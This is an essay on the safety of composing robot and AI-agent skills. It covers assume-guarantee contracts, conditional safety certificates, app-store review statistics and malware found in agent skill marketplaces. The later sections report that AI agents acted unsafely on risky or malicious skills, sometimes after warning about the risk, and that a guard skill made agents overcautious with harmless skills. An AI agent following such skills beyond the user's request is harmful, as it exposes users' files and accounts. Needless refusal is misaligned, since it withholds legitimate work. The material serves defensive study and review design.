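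These methods are fast because they rely on descriptions of the skills and never run them together. If nobody has written the rule that connects hot drinks with handing things over, the program will report the tea case as safe.

### When one skill spoils the start of the next

The closure model also assumes that a capability stays available once the system has it, which is often false for physical skills. A gripper holding a cup can't open a door, and an arm that has just opened a cupboard may have blocked its own way to the kettle. In each case, the closure check would list both skills as available, even though running one has made the other fail.

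*Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) explains that a separately trained skill works only from a limited range of starting states, so it fails if the previous skill ends outside that range. *Long-VLA* (2025) found that newer robot models, of the same type as OpenVLA, still succeed less often when they perform subtasks in sequence than when they perform the same subtasks separately.

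In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) isolated the causes in simulation. They took ten tabletop skills of π0.5, a pretrained network that controls a robot arm, and tested 64 ordered pairs ten times each. The skills succeeded 98.0% of the time alone but only 14.2% of the time directly after another skill. Returning the arm to its starting pose between skills raised this to 82.8%. Hiding the displaced objects from the camera without moving them barely helped. Putting the objects back where they belonged raised success to 92.8% and cut collisions from about 17% of runs to 2%.

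In one pair of skills, the robot opened a drawer and then had to push a plate. Even with its arm back in the starting pose, it hit the open drawer in all ten runs, whereas it succeeded in all ten runs with the drawer closed. The network repeated its usual movement whether or not the drawer was in the way. The same open drawer badly disrupted five of the nine skills that could follow and left three almost unaffected, so a general rule such as "an open drawer is an obstacle" would be too crude.

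Robots do worse on longer household tasks. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested skills for moving, grasping, placing and opening doors in simulation. The skills succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs from clean starting positions. When a planner chained them into tasks such as making popcorn, the robot completed 19.5% of the planned steps on average. In a typical handover failure, the robot drives to a can and stops where its camera can see the can but its gripper can't reach it.

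Some decline is inevitable in a long plan. If each step in a twelve-step plan succeeded 90% of the time and the first failure ended the run, the robot would complete 54% of the plan on average. The observed figure is much lower, even though the robot could retry. There were only three runs per task and as few as six for some single skills, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Xu, Shang and Ferrara (2026), in *Don't Drop the BATON*, cite a similar contrast for π0.5, which succeeds on 97% of single-skill tasks but finishes only 21.5% of long ones. Those figures come from different benchmarks, so harder tasks may explain part of that gap.

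A skill can also succeed in a way that makes the next skill fail. In *HANDFUL*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-fingered robot hand to grasp a block in nine ways, with an average success rate of about 95%. The hand then had to do a second task, such as pressing a button, without dropping the block. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of the results, success at the second task ranged from 0% to 78% depending on the grasp, although all nine grasps would have scored about the same on a test of grasping alone. A firm grip can occupy the finger needed to press the button.

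Better coordination can narrow the gap. *LiLo-VLA* (2026) uses a conventional motion planner to position the arm before each skill, and replans after a failure. It averaged an 85% success rate on eight real-world tasks with up to eight skills each.

Zhang and colleagues predicted collisions without testing every pair of skills. They collected 37 to 89 successful runs of each skill alone and recorded the space that the arm and anything it carried passed through. Before starting a skill, the robot checks whether an earlier skill has left something in that space. If a drawer is in the way, a program of about 30 lines closes it, which worked in 98.6% of attempts. On chains of three or four steps involving drawers, the completion rate rose from 29.7% with the skills in random order to 93.8% with planned ordering and such repairs.

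With this method, a store with 200 skills would need to make 200 measurements rather than test 39,800 ordered pairs. The researchers have tested it only in simulation, mostly with an arm in a fixed workspace. A robot that drives around a home would need measurements relative to the objects it handles. The method could prevent "Make tea" from swinging a full kettle into a cupboard door that another skill left open, but it would not stop the robot from giving tea to the toddler, because nothing would be in the arm's way.

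## Contracts that state when a skill may be used

The developers of "Make tea" and "Hand over" could prevent a scalding, even if they never meet, if each wrote down what their skill needs and what it delivers. Engineers call such a statement an assume-guarantee contract. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines it as a set of assumptions A about what a component receives and a set of guarantees G about what it delivers whenever the assumptions hold.

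A skill meets its contract if its assumptions (A) imply its guarantees (G). An implication with a false premise is true, so a skill that runs when its assumptions fail can do anything without breaking its contract. If the contract for "Hand over" assumes that the object is cool, the developer has promised nothing about hot objects. Something other than the skill therefore has to check the assumptions before the skill runs.

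### A 95 °C cup and a 45 °C limit

Let T be the temperature of the cup and its contents. "Make tea" guarantees T < 95 °C. "Hand over" assumes T < 45 °C and guarantees that the object reaches the recipient's hand without falling. Two skills can run one after the other if whatever the first guarantees implies what the second assumes:

T < 95 must imply T < 45

A cup at 80 °C satisfies the left side and violates the right, so the check rejects the pair. It would reject the pair even if most cups had cooled to 40 °C by the time anyone asked for them, because the rule covers everything "Make tea" is allowed to deliver.

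*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the general formula for joining contracts. Each guarantee is first rewritten as "G holds or A fails". The joint contract is then

G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The pair guarantees everything that each skill guarantees. Its surroundings must satisfy both skills' assumptions, except where the skills' own guarantees already ensure them. If "Make tea" guaranteed a cup below 40 °C, the surroundings would not have to satisfy the temperature assumption. With the cup at 95 °C, the assumption remains, and nobody in the kitchen can satisfy it, because "Make tea" alone determines how hot the cup is.

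The same algebra includes an operation, called the quotient, that can work out what a refused pair lacks. It finds the least demanding contract for a missing part that would make the whole meet its requirement. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) applies the quotient to systems of AI agents. Here the missing part is a skill that accepts a cup at up to 95 °C and returns it below 45 °C, by waiting or adding cold water.

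### The assumption nobody wrote down

Now suppose the developer of "Hand over" tested it with books, cardigans and remote controls, but didn't consider hot objects. The contract has no temperature assumption, so any temperature is acceptable. T < 95 trivially implies this, and the check passes. The robot and the tea are the same as before, so the hazard remains. The software compared the two documents correctly, but the hazard wasn't described in either.

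The omission even makes the skill look better. In contract theory, one contract can replace another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. By that rule, the "Hand over" with the omission is a valid replacement for the one without it, and a store that ranked skills by how many other skills they work with would rank it higher.

In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate argue that people cannot reliably list everything their software depends on, however hard they try, and that no proof can establish that a formal model hasn't oversimplified the world. They describe the safety contracts of reusable components as guesses about what some future system will require. The best-known failure of this kind is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path could never produce a horizontal velocity too large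 for the software to store. Ariane 5 exceeded that limit, and the rocket was destroyed less than a minute after launch.

A store could reduce the problem by requiring every skill that handles objects to give limits for temperature, weight, sharpness and contents. A skill with an empty field would match nothing. This would catch the tea case, but not a hazard missing from the form, such as "Hand over" filling the hand that a person needs for "Walking support". Developers would also be tempted to enter "any temperature" to make their skills more widely compatible, so the store would have to ask for evidence that the skills work at the limits they claim.

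### Conditional safety certificates

With a single 45 °C limit, a robot could not serve hot tea even to an adult who lives alone. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, allow several guarantees with different conditions. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed them at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering.

*WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) describes certificates built from guarantees, demands and runtime evidence. Guarantees are what a component offers, demands are what it needs other components to guarantee, and runtime evidence shows that any other necessary conditions hold at the time, as a sensor reading might. A formula of ANDs and ORs connects each guarantee to its demands and evidence. Safety experts check the argument and issue the certificate during development, as they would an ordinary one, but the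 machines evaluate its conditions when they meet each other.

One example of the use of ConSerts is a tractor that pulls a round baler, where the baler controls the tractor's speed and steering. Products already on the market worked only for fixed pairs that the manufacturers had analyzed together, since there were too many combinations to analyze. With ConSerts, the baling application could offer three levels of guarantee. The highest allows full automation, the middle one allows it only in certain areas, and the default rules out automatic steering and automatic starts from a standstill. A tractor that lurches forward is more dangerous near houses than in an empty field, so its GPS position can serve as evidence. Evaluation starts with devices that depend on no others, such as a sensor, and works up to the baling application.

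"Hand over" could have three levels too:

1. It gives an object to anyone if another skill guarantees that the object is below 45 °C.
2. It gives a hotter drink to an adult if the cup has a closed lid and the camera software recognizes an adult.
3. Otherwise it puts the object on a high shelf and tells the owner.

"Make tea" can't meet the requirement in the first level, so the robot looks for the evidence in the second. If a two-year-old is asking, the robot should reach the third level. The weak point is now the camera software. If it mistakes the child for a short adult, the formula gives the wrong answer even though its logic is correct.

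Someone also has to be responsible for the combination. In the tractor example, the manufacturers are assumed to have agreed that whoever makes the baling application is responsible for the whole system. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) generalize this in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, arguing that one system should organize the cooperation and take responsibility for it while it lasts. On the home robot, the planner combines the skills, so the robot maker is the natural candidate. Skill stores would need a similar agreement.

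### The bin-picking robot

Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an open handbook on ConSerts, works through a factory case in which a robot arm on a workbench picks parts out of boxes while a person brings and removes the boxes. The main danger is that the arm hits the person, so it may move only at speeds that let it stop before somebody reaches it.

The laser scanner guarantees that nobody can reach the arm for a certain number of seconds. The workspace subtracts network delays from this time and passes the guarantee on, provided a health and safety engineer has approved the installation. Each of the arm's several speed modes requires a guaranteed time at least as long as the arm's worst-case stopping time.

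The handbook assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. The figures below are invented, but the method is the handbook's:

- The scanner takes 0.095 s to respond, during which the person covers 152 mm.
- Measurement error and reflections use up another 100 mm.
- The allowance for someone reaching in, with the scanner at a height of 300 mm, is 1,080 mm.

The first 1,332 mm of the monitored zone therefore provide no time to stop. If the zone is 2,132 mm deep, the remaining 800 mm provide 0.5 s, or 0.45 s after a network delay of 0.05 s. The contract then allows a slow mode that stops in 0.3 s but not a fast mode that needs 0.6 s. Making the zone 240 mm deeper would allow the fast mode.

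A larger guaranteed range is better for stopping time, but a smaller one is better for temperature. The handbook's software therefore lets the engineer choose, for each quantity, whether the guaranteed range must lie inside the demanded range or contain it. With the wrong choice for temperature, the software would approve the tea because the guaranteed range, 0–95 °C, contains the demanded range, 0–45 °C.

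After the components pass this check, a small program called a monitor keeps evaluating the evidence while the robot works. It takes a majority vote over recent readings, so one bad reading doesn't decide the result. In the handbook's sample code, an unknown reading counts as false, which withholds the guarantee if a sensor stops sending readings.

Fraunhofer has implemented parts of this in working tools that check whether ConSerts fit together and turn them into monitors. *Live in ConSerts* (Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos, 2021) reports that generating monitors this way was feasible in a robot-assisted manufacturing case. The bin-picking scenario, whose risk assessment considers a real demonstrator, came from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

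The risk assessment and the sample robot program are illustrations. The handbook warns readers not to treat the assessment as complete or correct. The program feeds the monitor a constant speed of 5 m/s instead of a sensor reading, and it uses a version of the Robot Operating System that the handbook rules out for safety-critical work. The developers also could not yet verify the step that turns the monitor's source code into a running program. The published measurements cover how fast the monitor runs and how large it is, so they don't show whether it prevents injuries.

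### Contracts in a robot design tool

Contracts can also expose a mismatch before anyone builds the robot. RobMoSys' *Safety Component Composition for Robots (SafeCC4Robot)* describes an EU-funded project to let manufacturers use suppliers' components in different robots without losing system-level safety. For this project, Martinez, Ruiz and colleagues added contracts to a graphical design tool (*Assumptions and Guarantees for Composable Models in Papyrus for Robotics*, 2021).

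In their example, a camera guarantees a new image every 1000/f milliseconds, where f is its frame rate. The controller of a fast vehicle assumes that images arrive at most 11 ms apart, which requires 90 frames per second. If the designer leaves the camera at 15 frames per second, images arrive 67 ms apart and the tool reports the conflict. The tool could not yet check a component's behavior against its own contract, so it would not detect a camera that dropped half its frames.

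In *Modelling the Component-based Architecture and Safety Contracts of ArmAssist in Papyrus*, the team then modeled ArmAssist, a tabletop robot that helps stroke patients exercise an arm. The tool can check some safety rules from the design alone. One such rule is that the robot should weigh at least 7 kg so that a patient is unlikely to lift it off the table. Other rules depend on live values and must be checked during the exercise.

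One of those rules appears to be written backwards. Patients tend to overreach when the robot records their range of movement, so the designers wanted to reduce the recorded limits by 10%. But the printed formula requires the target to be at least 0.9 × the recorded limit. If the recorded limit is 30 cm, the formula allows a target of 40 cm and rules out a safe one of 20 cm. This may be only a slip in the paper, but a monitor generated from the formula would have the same error.

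### What standards leave to the integrator

ISO 22166-1, published in 2021, sets requirements for the modules of service robots and for combining them. A later part defines a common information model for describing modules. ISO 22166-1 includes guidance on applying existing safety standards to modules, but it is explicitly not a safety standard. The integrator, the company that assembles the robot, is responsible for showing that the combination is safe.

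Carmakers have a practice that is closer to installing downloaded skills. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", such as a microcontroller, without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier assumes what the car will require of the part and develops it to meet those requirements. The carmaker must then show that the assumptions hold in the actual car. If they don't, somebody has to change the part or the car, or produce new evidence.

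Graydon and Bate describe the work this leaves for the integrator, who checks the declared assumptions, searches systematically for violations of undeclared ones, and considers what new hazards the part could introduce. If the software has to be recompiled for a different processor, the integrator also reruns its tests. Graydon and Bate propose labeling each contract with how much confidence it deserves and whether it might still change, because developers often publish estimates and well-supported guarantees in the same format.

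A carmaker has engineers to do this for each model. On the home robot, integration happens when the owner taps "install". The host runtime can compare declared assumptions in a fraction of a second, but searching for undeclared ones takes people who know the whole robot and work backwards from the accident. Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* about trucks that drive close together under computer control. A safe distance depends on both trucks, so nobody can define it by studying one. Similarly, somebody has to think of the accident with the child and the tea before dividing the job of preventing it between the two contracts.

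### Skills without clear preconditions

Contracts suit program code better than trained networks. A programmer can write the condition "the cup must be upright" and test for it. A network trained on recordings contains no such condition, and the starting positions from which it works have no sharp boundary. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis on verifiable robots, argues that a network that produces movements supplies only part of what a planner needs, because the planner also needs a description of what will be true afterwards.

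*Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes skills trained to generate a movement together with the probability that each of several named conditions, such as "the door is open", will hold as the movement unfolds. A conventional planner compares these predictions with each skill's preconditions and effects. In a simulated test, the researchers closed a door that the robot had just opened. The system detected the change, ran the door-opening skill again and returned to its task.

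The predictions were 92% to 94% accurate in a simple two-dimensional task and 82% to 91% in more realistic kitchen simulations, depending on the version of the network. This accuracy is useful for planning but far too low for a safety limit. People still wrote the list of conditions by hand, so it would include "the cup is hot" only if someone had thought of that.

Rui and colleagues, whose chained skills completed so few steps, tried requiring the target to be within the arm's reach, not just in the same area as the robot, before moving on to the next skill. With this stricter condition, the system detected 12 more cases in which the robot wasn't ready, and the robot made 25 more attempts to reposition itself. It then turned on a radio, which it had failed to do before. Poor movement control remained the main cause of failure. The researchers suggest deriving the condition automatically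 from whichever skill comes next, which would amount to applying the joining rule during the task.

Another response is to attach probabilities to contracts. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026), a trained component meets its contract if it has at least a stated probability of achieving each listed event within a time limit. Suppose "Make tea" delivers a suitable cup in 99% of runs, and "Hand over" succeeds 98% of the time with every kind of suitable cup. The pair should then succeed in at least 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, of runs. This bound may not hold if the 98% is an average over the cups in the developer's laboratory, because "Make tea" may use a cup that "Hand over" usually drops.

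A skill's success rate also depends on how success is defined. *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for verifying systems with learned components, measures the probability that a run satisfies "A implies G", so runs in which the assumption fails count as satisfying the contract. If nine out of ten objects were too hot for "Hand over", the skill could drop all the others and still score 90%. A store should therefore publish the success rate among runs in which the assumptions held and, separately, how often they held.

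Schneider, Reich and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet produce strong evidence that a trained component will always work as intended. They recommend making a separate, simpler mechanism responsible for safety. For the tea, the host runtime could do this if the gripper had a temperature sensor. The robot maker would own the contract for that check and could test it without knowing what any network had learned.

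### A shared vocabulary

Two contracts can be compared only if their developers use words the same way. Suppose both developers write "temperature", but one means the tea and the other the outside of the cup. An insulated mug can hold tea at 90 °C and have an outer surface at 35 °C. If "Make tea" reports the surface temperature, the check passes, and the child gets scalding tea in a mug that is comfortable to hold. Software can catch it when developers mix up Celsius and Fahrenheit, as Fraunhofer's tools do by attaching units to numbers, but it can't determine which object a developer meant.

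ConSerts depend on somebody settling such definitions in advance. Fraunhofer IESE expects standards bodies or similar institutions to do this for each field. A robot maker with its own store could move faster by publishing a list of terms and rejecting skills that don't use them. This would work within one store, but a developer who wanted to sell the same skill for three makers' robots might have to write three contracts, and could leave out an assumption each time they rewrote the contract in another maker's terms. Farm machinery had a head start because manufacturers had already standardized how tractors and implements communicate, but the standard specified how the baler could command a tractor, not how safely the tractor would respond.

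## What app stores and agent skill marketplaces show about review

Robot stores have published little about how they review skills, so the best evidence comes from stores for other software. Phone app stores have checked third-party software for more than a decade. Voice assistants and AI agents also have stores for third-party skills, and researchers have measured how well some of them keep out bad skills. Unlike the software in these stores, robot skills can physically handle dangerous things such as boiling water, so some of these review methods suit robots better than others.

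### How phone app review works

Review starts with the developer's identity. Google verifies developers so that a banned one can't easily return under another name. Apple rejected more than 138,000 developer enrollments in 2025, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

Software then scans each submission. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes. Apple's software looks for malicious patterns, compares the app with existing ones and flags suspicious changes in updates. Both companies also employ human reviewers, who use the software's results to decide where to look closely.

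Permissions limit the damage when reviewers misjudge an app. The phone's operating system blocks an app's access to the camera, location or contacts until the user agrees. Reviewers also check which permissions an app requests, and Google reports that in 2025 it prevented more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data.

The stores can also remove an app after publishing it. Google rechecks published apps, and its Play Protect software scans the apps on people's phones, including those from outside its store. Apple closed 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, nearly all for fraud. It received 26,305 appeals against app removals that year and restored only 423 apps.

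### What the rejection figures leave out

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 9,100,620 submissions reviewed and 2,093,244 rejected, or 23%. Apple also removed 166,899 apps from its store, which offers about 2.2 million. Google (2026) reports that in 2025 it blocked more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts.

Much of app review has little to do with harm. Only 7% of Apple's rejected submissions broke a guideline in its safety section, while 65% broke one in the performance section, which covers problems such as crashes and unfinished apps. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them. Apple's removals included 90,608 apps for fraud and 72,271 because they were outdated.

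The figures also don't measure how many harmful apps got through. The number of bad apps a store blocks depends on both the number developers submit and the share reviewers catch. Google's 1.75 million blocked apps could be 99% of 1.77 million bad submissions, with about 18,000 reaching the store, or half of 3.5 million, with 1.75 million reaching it.

A year-to-year change in the number of blocked apps is just as ambiguous. Google blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024 and about a quarter fewer in 2025. It attributes the drop to its defenses discouraging bad developers. That may be right, but the number would also have fallen if reviewers had missed more bad apps.

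Removals are more informative because they count apps that got in. In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary puzzle games, calculators and the like, and were then changed to commit fraud. This is a minimum, since it includes only the apps Apple found. Many of them may have been harmless when reviewed, so the figure doesn't measure reviewers' mistakes. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) notes that deceptive apps still sometimes get past Apple's review, but gives no rate.

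To measure the rate, someone has to submit apps that they know break the rules and count how many the store accepts.

### A direct test of review

*Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) tested the review process for voice assistant apps, which Amazon calls skills and Google called actions. Between April 2019 and July 2020, the team at Clemson University wrote hundreds of these apps, each designed to break one of 55 content or privacy policies. Some recited facts and slipped in an advertisement or a hateful remark. Others offered a child a story and asked for the child's name in the opening sentence, where a reviewer could hardly miss it. Five security researchers confirmed that each app broke a policy. The team removed the offending content soon after approval so that no real users would hear it.

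| Type of app | Submitted | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google Assistant, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google Assistant, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

The 100% approval rate for Alexa includes resubmissions. Amazon approved 193 of the 234 skills (82%) on the first attempt, and the other 41 after the researchers revised and resubmitted them with the violation still in place. Google still rejected 233 of its actions after resubmission.

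The reviewers normally tried fewer than three spoken replies per skill. Amazon's reviewers also seemed to rely on a form in which developers declare what their skill does. In one case they typed full names into a children's skill that asked for them and then approved it, although the form listed the skill as collecting no personal information. They rejected another skill twice, for different reasons, and then approved it unchanged. The researchers once submitted 20 skills from one account within ten minutes, each with a different violation, and Amazon approved all of them the same day.

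These rates apply to skills designed to break the rules, not to published skills in general. When Cheng and colleagues examined 755 children's skills already in Amazon's store, they found violations in 31, or about 4%, even though they had chosen skills that seemed more likely to have problems because they had low ratings or a privacy policy. Most developers probably weren't trying to break the rules, so a store with very weak review could still look fairly clean.

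Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On*, trace much of the problem to developers being able to run a skill's code on their own servers. Reviewers couldn't read code kept there, so they had to judge the skill by talking to it, which could take a long time if the skill had many branches. The developer could also change the code after approval without Amazon or Google noticing, which in the researchers' view made certification "effectively" voluntary.

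Both companies have since changed their systems. Amazon told the Clemson team that it had added certification checks. Third-party actions on Google's assistant stopped working on June 13, 2023, according to Google's *Conversational Actions sunset overview*. Amazon's *Build Alexa+ Add-ons* requires add-ons for the newer Alexa+ assistant to pass certification before going live, and developers must submit updates for certification too. The requirements in Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-on Certification Guidelines* include error handling, data privacy and accurate descriptions. The 2020 acceptance rates therefore describe earlier systems and can't be used to judge Alexa+.

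A weakness may remain because, in one of the two ways to build an Alexa+ add-on, Amazon still sends customers' requests to the developer's server. Developers have to redeploy an add-on when they change its tools, but Amazon doesn't control the code that answers a request. A robot store would have the same problem if "Make tea" downloaded its movements from the developer's server each morning, because the robot could then pour in a way the reviewers hadn't approved.

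### What users understand when they give permission

A permission prompt leaves part of the review to the user, who may know very little about the app. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 203 American users of the Alexa and Google voice assistants. Only about 10% said they definitely knew what personal data their skills could collect. Yet 71% of Alexa users and 90% of Google users said they probably or definitely trusted the company to detect inappropriate content. Among parents of children under 13, a third of Alexa users and just under half of Google users said they tested children's skills at least half the time before enabling them.

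The sample was small, especially for parents, and everyone in it was a paid online worker. The questions were also about data collection in general, not particular prompts. The results still suggest that many people accept a skill because they assume somebody else has checked it.

Consent can also be too broad to mean much. Amazon asked parents for permission when they enabled their first children's skill, but not when they enabled others on the same account. Five of the 36 parents in the survey who used Alexa weren't sure whether they had given permission.

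A permission prompt also controls only one way for a skill to get information or access. Alexa skills needed permission to read an address from the user's account, but Seymour and colleagues point out that a skill could ask the user to say it aloud. On the home robot, a skill without permission to open the medicine cabinet could ask the robot's owner to leave it open.

Robots make permission prompts harder to answer well. An owner who wants the skill to work has to say yes to "Allow 'Make tea' to move the arm?", because it can't make tea otherwise. To judge the risk, the owner would need to know how fast the arm moves with a full kettle and how close it comes to people. A better question would be "Allow this skill to carry hot liquids while a child is in the room?" Most parents could answer that, though their answer matters only if the robot can detect the child and enforce the rule. Visitors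 never see the prompt, even when they are standing next to the kettle.

### Skills for software agents

An agent skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts that the agent can run. It is the software counterpart of the half-page "make tea" skill for a robot whose planner is a language model. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) reports that 44% of the skills collected from ClawHub contained a script, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere. Most skills therefore contain only instructions, which a scanner that looks only for dangerous code would not check.

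ClawHub is a skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that skills run with the agent's own authority, so a malicious skill, once installed, can use the same files, passwords and logged-in accounts as the agent.

Koi, a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early 2026 and classified 341, or 12%, as malicious. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, reports that 335 of the 341 came from what appeared to be a single campaign. According to The Hacker News (2026), these skills tried to infect users' computers with a program that steals data from Macs. The 12% figure therefore mostly reflects that campaign, without which Koi would have found six malicious skills, or 0.2%.

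By February 16, Koi (2026) had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had dropped to about 8%.

The security company Snyk examined a similar set of skills. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snyk's scanner found at least one critical-level problem in 534 of 3,984 skills, or 13.4%. Snyk's researchers checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed that 76 were malicious. At least eight confirmed malicious skills were still available on ClawHub when the article was published. The article describes the sample in one place as skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skills.sh, and in another as everything ClawHub had hosted up to February 3.

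Koi counted 341 malicious skills and Snyk only 76, in much the same store at about the same time. The companies may have used different definitions or captured the store on different days. Bitdefender put the malicious share at about 17% of the skills it analyzed, according to Unit 42. Koi and Snyk both sell security products, and Snyk's article recommends its own scanner, so each benefits when its readers are worried. The malware is still real, but this incentive is a good reason to check what each total includes.

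### Flawed, malicious and wrongly flagged skills

Snyk reported a critical finding in 534 skills and confirmed 76 skills as malicious, meaning that their developers wrote them to do harm. A skill that is only flawed can expose its user by accident, for example by printing a password where other programs can read it. If all 76 were among the 534, Snyk confirmed malice in about one in seven of the skills with a critical finding. The other 458 could be flawed, harmless, or malicious but unconfirmed.

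A malicious "Make tea" skill for a robot might send video of the kitchen to a stranger, while a flawed one might pour too fast for a small cup and scald someone. A store should ban the developer of the malicious skill and could ask the other developer to fix the flaw. But a scald is just as harmful when the developer meant well, so review for robots has to look for carelessness as thoroughly as for malice.

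Holzbauer and colleagues investigated how many warnings are false alarms. They collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and compared the results of several scanners. The share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Five scanners had all examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these skills, but 6,032 were flagged by only one. All five flagged only 33.

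The researchers then took skills that two scanners had both rated as risky and used an AI model to compare each one with the documentation and code of the GitHub project it came from. A skill that reads passwords, for example, looks alarming on its own but makes sense inside a password manager. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious after this comparison.

This is good evidence that scanners raise far too many alarms, but 0.52% isn't the share of skills that are malicious. The recheck left out ClawHub, where Koi and Snyk had found their malware, because its skills lacked a GitHub project to compare with. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker could build an innocent-looking project around a malicious skill. Two people checked a sample by hand and judged all 18 available projects benign. By the formula used earlier for clean trials of "Make tea", that result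 is compatible with a rate of bad projects as high as 15%.

Even a fairly accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a store has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious, and its scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 malicious skills and 1,980 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its warnings will be correct. A human reviewer who spent ten minutes on each warning would need 345 hours. Automated checks of the surrounding project are much cheaper, and Holzbauer and colleagues spent about $24 running them on a sample of 3,000 skills.

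Marketplaces added automatic scanning after the early reports of malware, and harmful skills still turned up afterwards.

### When an agent runs a risky skill

If a bad skill gets through review, the agent that runs it might still notice the danger. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested this with real skills in *OpenSkillRisk*. They started with 175,891 skills from two public marketplaces, narrowed them down with a scanner and AI models, and had human experts check the final 263. Of these, 139 were malicious under any circumstances. The other 124 could be safe if the user clearly authorized what they did, but dangerous if the agent followed them beyond what the user had asked for.

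Each skill came with an ordinary task that an agent could complete safely. The researchers ran the tasks in a sealed-off environment with fake passwords and simulated online services, and told the agents to put the user's goals above a skill's instructions. They tested 15 combinations of an AI model and the software that lets it act.

Agents took unsafe actions in 17% of cases with the best combination and 53% with the worst. AI companies have since released stronger models, so current rates may well be lower. An AI model also judged the results, although the researchers report that other AI judges largely agreed with it.

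On average, agents acted unsafely with 22.0% of the plainly malicious skills and 35.6% of those whose danger depended on context. The knife skill in the earlier example is context-dependent because it is safe until a child walks into the kitchen. A robot's planner would have an even harder task than these software agents because it must recognize the relevant context through a camera.

Agents that noticed a risk sometimes acted unsafely anyway. One system, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, explicitly warned about the risk in 73% of cases and acted unsafely in 27%, including 8% in which it did both. Some agents gave their warning only after the unsafe step. A software user may still have time to change a stolen password, but a warning that a cup is hot comes too late once the robot has handed it over.

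Liu and colleagues also wrote a "guard" skill that explains how to recognize risky skills. When they loaded it before the task, unsafe actions fell by 11 to 21 percentage points in the four models they tested, but the agents became overcautious with 22.5% of a separate set of harmless skills. When the agents had to decide whether to read the guard, that rate was only 1.9%, but the guard reduced unsafe actions much less. If a robot refused harmless tasks about one time in five, its users would probably soon switch the guard off.

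### Identity, signing and removal on a robot

Verifying developers' identities should work as well for robots as for phones. One campaign supplied nearly all the malicious skills in Koi's first audit, and Snyk found someone who had generated more than 40 from the same pattern. Both would have been harder if every account had to belong to a verified person or company. A verified name also gives an injured owner somebody to contact.

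Strict checks could drive away hobbyists, who make many of the skills for small robots. Google is trying a compromise that lets students and hobbyists skip full verification if they distribute an app to only a limited number of devices. A robot store could copy this, perhaps with a lower device limit for robots strong enough to hurt someone. However, identity checks do not prevent honest mistakes, such as releasing "Hand over" without testing it with a hot cup.

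Robot skill stores can use digital signatures too. After reviewing "Make tea", the store can sign the package, and the robot can refuse any version that differs by even one character. The store should also keep its own copy instead of linking to one elsewhere. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills, one with 2,032 downloads, whose listings pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects. A stranger could have taken over those addresses and supplied something else.

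A signature protects only what is inside the package. iPhone apps have signatures, yet thousands changed their behavior after approval, perhaps because an app can fetch new content from a server. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on outside content that could change what they did. A robot store could require skills that move the arm to contain all their own instructions. That requirement would be harder to apply to a skill that adapts in the home, since the signature would cover the original program but not its later revisions.

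Fast removal is also worth copying, but it achieves less on a robot. A bank can refund a fraudulent payment after Apple removes the app responsible, but nobody can undo a burn. Suppose a faulty "Make tea" skill scalds someone once in 10,000 runs, and 5,000 households each run it ten times a day. That makes five scalds a day, so if the store takes three days to notice the pattern and disable the skill, about 15 people will have been burned.

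Three days may be optimistic. Seymour and colleagues mention an Alexa skill that still asked for personal data more than two years after researchers reported it. Owners may also fail to notice or report near misses.

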